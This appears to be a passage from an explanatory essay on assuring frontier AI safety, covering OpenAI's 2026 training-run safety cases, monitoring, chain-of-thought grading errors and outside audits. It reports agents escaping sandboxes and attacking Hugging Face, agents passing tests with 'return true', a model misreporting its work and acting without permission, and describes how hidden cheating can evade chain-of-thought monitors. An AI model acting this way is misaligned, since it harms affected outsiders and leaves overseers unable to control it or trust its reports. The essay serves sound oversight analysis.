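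Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both suggest ways to find out. Physicists who don't work on string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from AI models that haven't seen those results. String theorists already know the results, so they can tell whether debate led the other physicists to the right answers.

The last approach is to examine a model's internals. If researchers could tell what a model was trying to do, they could have some confidence in its work even where they couldn't judge the work directly. To rely on this, they would have to show that their tools are accurate on models more capable than those used to develop the tools. One way to test the tools is to train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether people who don't know the objective can find it. These tests have to keep getting harder, because an objective that researchers planted may be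 easier to find than one that arose by itself.

Examining a model's internals could settle the question of scheming more directly than the other approaches. But it wouldn't remove the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, since a model that isn't scheming can still be wrong.

### How far trust has to rest on the process

The case for the process thesis is that people will soon be unable to check most of the research behind a safety assessment, and no test of the finished model can replace that research. A convincing paper is weaker evidence if the system that wrote it could have argued convincingly for the opposite conclusion. People then have to ask how the system came to be the way it is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly reflects this view, since the company now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the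 next stage.

One objection to the thesis is that much alignment research doesn't require trust in whoever did it. A proof that a proof checker's kernel accepts is valid whoever wrote it, and people can measure whether a training method improves behaviour on new tests. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher will mostly take ordinary experimental research, which people judge fairly well. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for, where people can only think and argue. If somebody invented a reliable way to read a model's objectives, the model's ancestry would matter much less.

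The thesis seems right about the part of the research that people can't check, but it doesn't remove the need to examine products. Clymer accepts that the people at the start of the chain couldn't control the models at the end. He argues that they could still trust those models, because each model would have good grounds for trusting the next. The chain starts with Agent 0, and the grounds for trusting it are tests, audits and work that people have checked.

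Confidence in a process also has to rest on results that someone can grade. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team uses its own agents to try to find them. If the second team found only 60 of 100 errors, a developer would know that the review process misses a lot. If it found all 100, the developer would still have to ask whether the planted errors resembled those that agents make by accident.

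## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

If confidence in a model rests partly on how its developer made it, the developer has to show that the work went as planned. In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for showing this during training. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A team would have to write a safety case before starting or continuing such a training run with one of the company's most capable models.

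In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. In September, another agent got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training for 11 days.

### What the safety case has to cover

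The document should deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for a Chinese financial news site.

In the alignment training part of a safety case, the team explains how it avoids rewarding bad behaviour. A badly built task can teach a model to cheat, as StrongDM found when its agents passed their tests by writing "return true". OpenAI wants agents and people to look for and repair such tasks, and wants graders adjusted to penalise cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises it is being tested, and set a rate at which further training must stop. Automated graders should also never see the model's written reasoning.

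Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. The team has to secure both the sandbox and the infrastructure it runs on. To find gaps, OpenAI recommends using intermediate versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, its infrastructure, and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. This is a good test because the attacker is about as capable as the model the sandbox has to hold. But it works only if the attacking model uses its full ability, since a model that held back would make the sandbox look more secure than it is.

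OpenAI asks for monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all misbehaviour. High recall usually comes with false alarms. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 of a million sessions. A monitor that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one normal session in a thousand raises about 1,100 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. Staff who learn to expect false alarms may start to ignore alerts. A team also cannot measure recall on kinds of misbehaviour it doesn't know about.

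OpenAI's response to ignored alerts has become stricter. In August, the company expected staff to pause suspicious activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, though someone could still acknowledge the alert and let the run continue. By November OpenAI had also built a "Control Room", which can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The stop mechanism is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

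OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security.

### A dissenting report and three vetoes

Once the safety case is finished, a member of another team writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, with the advantage that the report's author didn't write the safety case.

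The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run should cover its safety case. The reviewers will probably miss some of the same problems, because they all read the same document and work for a company that wants to release the model.

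The value of dissent depends on how managers respond to it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. A compulsory dissenting report would at least have required a written answer.

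Its author would still be an employee, however. Around the time the guidelines appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the researchers warned their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because a dissenter often needs to discuss sensitive information.

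Several of the other rules concern records. OpenAI wants to keep transcripts of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use on storage that nobody can alter afterwards. This prevents agents from tampering with the evidence and engineers from changing it by accident. Teams should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Because of subliminal learning, a developer may need to find everything the model produced, including text that looks harmless.

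OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole. Internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check whether it holds. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the cause by experiment, for instance by repeating part of the training with one element removed. It would tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation was over.

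### Arguing about the run before the release

The guidelines change when OpenAI has to justify itself. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities. It required safeguards during development only if a model reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still applies mainly to models released to outsiders, and only in some cases to models used internally. The September guidelines apply to any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever OpenAI later does with the model.

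One reason for the change is that a model can cause harm before its release, as happened in the July attack. Another is that developers know things about a training run, such as which behaviour the graders rewarded, that tests of the finished model may not reveal. Developers who start a safety case at release have to reconstruct those facts or do without them.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI gave a broader account that divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model has no live internet access, and the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. In internal deployment, employees give the model access to the internet, company messages and code, so safety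 depends more on its alignment.

The safety case therefore gets harder to support as the model advances. Engineers can test a sandbox by attacking it, but they have no comparable test for whether a model will behave well when given new freedoms. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review the judgements made at each stage, which leaves some discretion over who reviews them.

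In September, OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true if teams now write safety cases but the evidence in them is still thin. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi didn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

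### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

News that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, came out on the same day as the guidelines. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

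In this case, bad test results stopped a release. The honesty problem is also the kind that matters most for assurance, because if an agent misreports its own work, its reports can't serve as evidence in any safety case, including the one for the next model.

But the cancellation cost OpenAI less than it might have. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and could keep selling it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the cancellation was part of the normal course of business because users wouldn't have liked the model. OpenAI also hopes to train further models from the same base. Stopping a product that is both unsafe and profitable would be a harder test. The decision was also about a release, so it doesn't yet show that a safety case can stop a training run.

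### Reasoning that the graders weren't supposed to see

The rule that graders mustn't see a model's reasoning predates September. OpenAI already had a strict policy against grading that reasoning, and in the spring it found that it had unknowingly broken the policy for months.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving, because a model that plans to cheat often writes that down. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning during training and gives a low score whenever it finds such a plan. The model can raise its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If the grader doesn't notice the cheating itself, training can reinforce either behavior. A monitor that later reads the reasoning would find no plan to cheat, and the developer might conclude that the model had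 stopped cheating even if it hadn't.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the training of several GPT-5 models. The company found the error when it built a system that automatically searches for pieces of reasoning in the material given to graders, and ran it on earlier training runs. SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* lists three kinds of mistake:

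| What the grader was scoring | Models affected | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| How useful an attempt was | GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.4 mini | under 0.6%; under 1.5% |
| Needless questions asking the user to confirm | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant; GPT-5.3 mini | not given |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 Instant; GPT-5.3 mini | under 0.3% |

GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI corrected the graders, extended the automatic search, and concluded that the mistake had not significantly damaged its ability to monitor the models.

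Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarizes the company's disclosures. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

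Redwood concluded that Anthropic's development process wasn't reliable enough for the pace of progress the company expects. It thought the errors should have been fairly easy to catch. A person who knew what to look for and read 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have found the error that affected 8% of episodes, because the chance that none of the samples would contain the error is about one in 4,000.

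Sampling would have been much less useful for finding the smaller error, which affected under 0.01% of samples. By the 3/t bound, a reader would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one case at a rate of 0.01%. Redwood suggests a better check for rare errors, which is to change only the reasoning in an attempt and see whether the score changes. A computer can do this many thousands of times.

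Redwood guessed that many groups at Anthropic had been building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for making sure every task hid the reasoning. It added that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning, so the company may have been more careful with the parts of its safety plan it considered central.

In the same article, published before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. Well-informed outsiders had therefore believed OpenAI's description of its process, and presumably OpenAI had too. A safety case can contain a false statement about training without anyone having lied. If OpenAI had written a safety case for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an honest author could have written "graders do not see the model's reasoning", much as the Nimrod's safety case listed an extinguisher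 that wasn't there.

### How far the outside review could go

OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its disclosure and changed the text in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the company, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the models that news of the accidental grading had caused the reviewer.

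As evidence, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no measurable difference in the scores they gave. It also found that a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour in the models stayed about the same over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same result, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

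These results rule out a large effect, but they would have missed a small one that Redwood described. In its example, the model mentions a wish for power in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Redwood assumed that 1.5% of attempts were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a higher share than the press report gave, so the grader would punish such a remark in about 15 attempts per million. This would hardly change the average score or the general measure of monitoring, but over a long enough run the model might still learn not to mention a wish for power.

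Whether this is realistic depends on how much training a company does, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders deliberately rewarded certain kinds of reasoning, and all but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the released models had. The reasoning changed little. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, but thought rare remarks about bad intentions might respond differently. It thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed such remarks.

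Redwood also considered how trust in OpenAI affects its verdict. A reader who assumes that OpenAI's undisclosed evidence supports its conclusion will find the analysis very reasonable. A reader who ignores every claim OpenAI makes without showing evidence will be a little less satisfied. If the reader assumes that OpenAI chose what to publish to reassure people, the disclosure is "absolutely not convincing". The outside review improved OpenAI's argument but couldn't replace the undisclosed evidence.

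Written reasoning could also become unreliable for other reasons. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so flaws in the older models' reasoning can pass to the new ones. Training that scores only a model's answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood thought either of these might matter more than the accidental grading, and warned against treating "no grading of the reasoning" as enough by itself.

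### What AI companies borrowed from older industries

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published two years before OpenAI's guidelines, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued for applying the method to the most capable models. They thought that having to state an argument would expose weak assumptions. For example, a company may have a rule that it adds safeguards when a model passes some capability threshold. Showing that the company followed the rule is easy, but a safety case also has to explain why models below the threshold are safe enough. They mostly discussed releases but mentioned the decision to start a training run as another possible use.

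Their standard requires whoever writes a safety case to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and to argue about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" would not be enough, because it describes a process. As an example objective, they suggest a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Tests alone can't support a claim like that, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave about flight software. By the same standard, a list of a training run's precautions becomes a safety case only when someone argues that together they keep the risk below a stated level.

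Buhl and colleagues thought developers of 2024 models could argue that their systems weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous systems, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure that such systems are safe.

Feakins and colleagues come from the older safety-case tradition, and they think AI developers have adopted the term without much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired, and they base it on a systematic search for hazards. Writers on AI have mostly treated it as a document for the moment of release, in which the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to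 fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They also found an AI safety case that went straight from a claim to its evidence with no argument connecting the two, the fault Tim Kelly had warned about in ordinary engineering.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by including training in the safety argument and requiring someone to keep checking whether the argument still holds. But they also split a model's development into pieces and require a separate safety case for each, which Feakins and colleagues rightly identify as a mistake. The guidelines leave out pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. If a trait came from that text, a team could write a sound safety case for its own stage without ever examining the cause.

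Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues report Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and co-authors, who argue that a developer needs only one persuasive case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases. In the older industries, testing and review continue until the system goes out of service, and the document's purpose is to bring together evidence about risks.

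This is a fair reply about the method, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's practical concern. If nobody can yet produce good evidence that a capable model won't misuse its abilities, that gap can be easy to miss in a well-organised argument, among better-supported claims about sandboxes and records. OpenAI's dissenting report could help if its author is free to write that the central claim lacks adequate support, and if someone then uses a veto.

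### Who checks the developer

Nearly everyone involved in OpenAI's procedure works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The accidental grading shows why internal review isn't enough, since the company was sincerely wrong about its own training. Several arrangements for outside checking were under way by December 2026, some much further along than others.

The most advanced approach is to put outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that staff of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its pace of development, would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic's employees may share information with them except in certain categories, such as "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI was still finalising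 contracts with outside assessors on 9 October and had signed up four organisations by late November.

Anthropic's exception could matter. The researchers OpenAI fired had worried that new architectures might make models more capable and their workings harder to follow. An evaluator who can read every transcript, but can't learn that the next model will do less of its reasoning in words, could be checking a source of evidence that is about to disappear. Companies have a reason to keep designs secret, because a leak would help their competitors, but they could let one or two evaluators see the designs and report only whether the monitoring would still work.

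Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation are also in a weak position, because the company can end the arrangement and they may soften their criticism in the hope of being invited again. Redwood openly invited similar work from other companies in its review of OpenAI, but still criticised the evidence.

A standards body could reduce that dependence by setting in advance what every company must show. In September, OpenAI committed to working with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up such a body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It was still only a plan in December 2026. The companies founding it would also be the ones it is meant to judge, so much would depend on who runs it and whether it can publish unfavourable findings.

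Governments have done less than the companies' critics want. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk little beyond its reputation. Illinois has an audit law, and a law is a firmer basis for outside checks than an invitation, which a company can withdraw after a bad report. Auditors working under a law would still need the kind of access that METR has been negotiating.

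On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the first test would be whether they can reliably monitor the model. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that shared limits would let a company be cautious without losing ground to rivals, and cited how the September pause had hurt OpenAI.

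OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. The measure is precise and takes little compute. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which is how many recent models gained their abilities.

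In early December, the proposal did not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity to encourage a common measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
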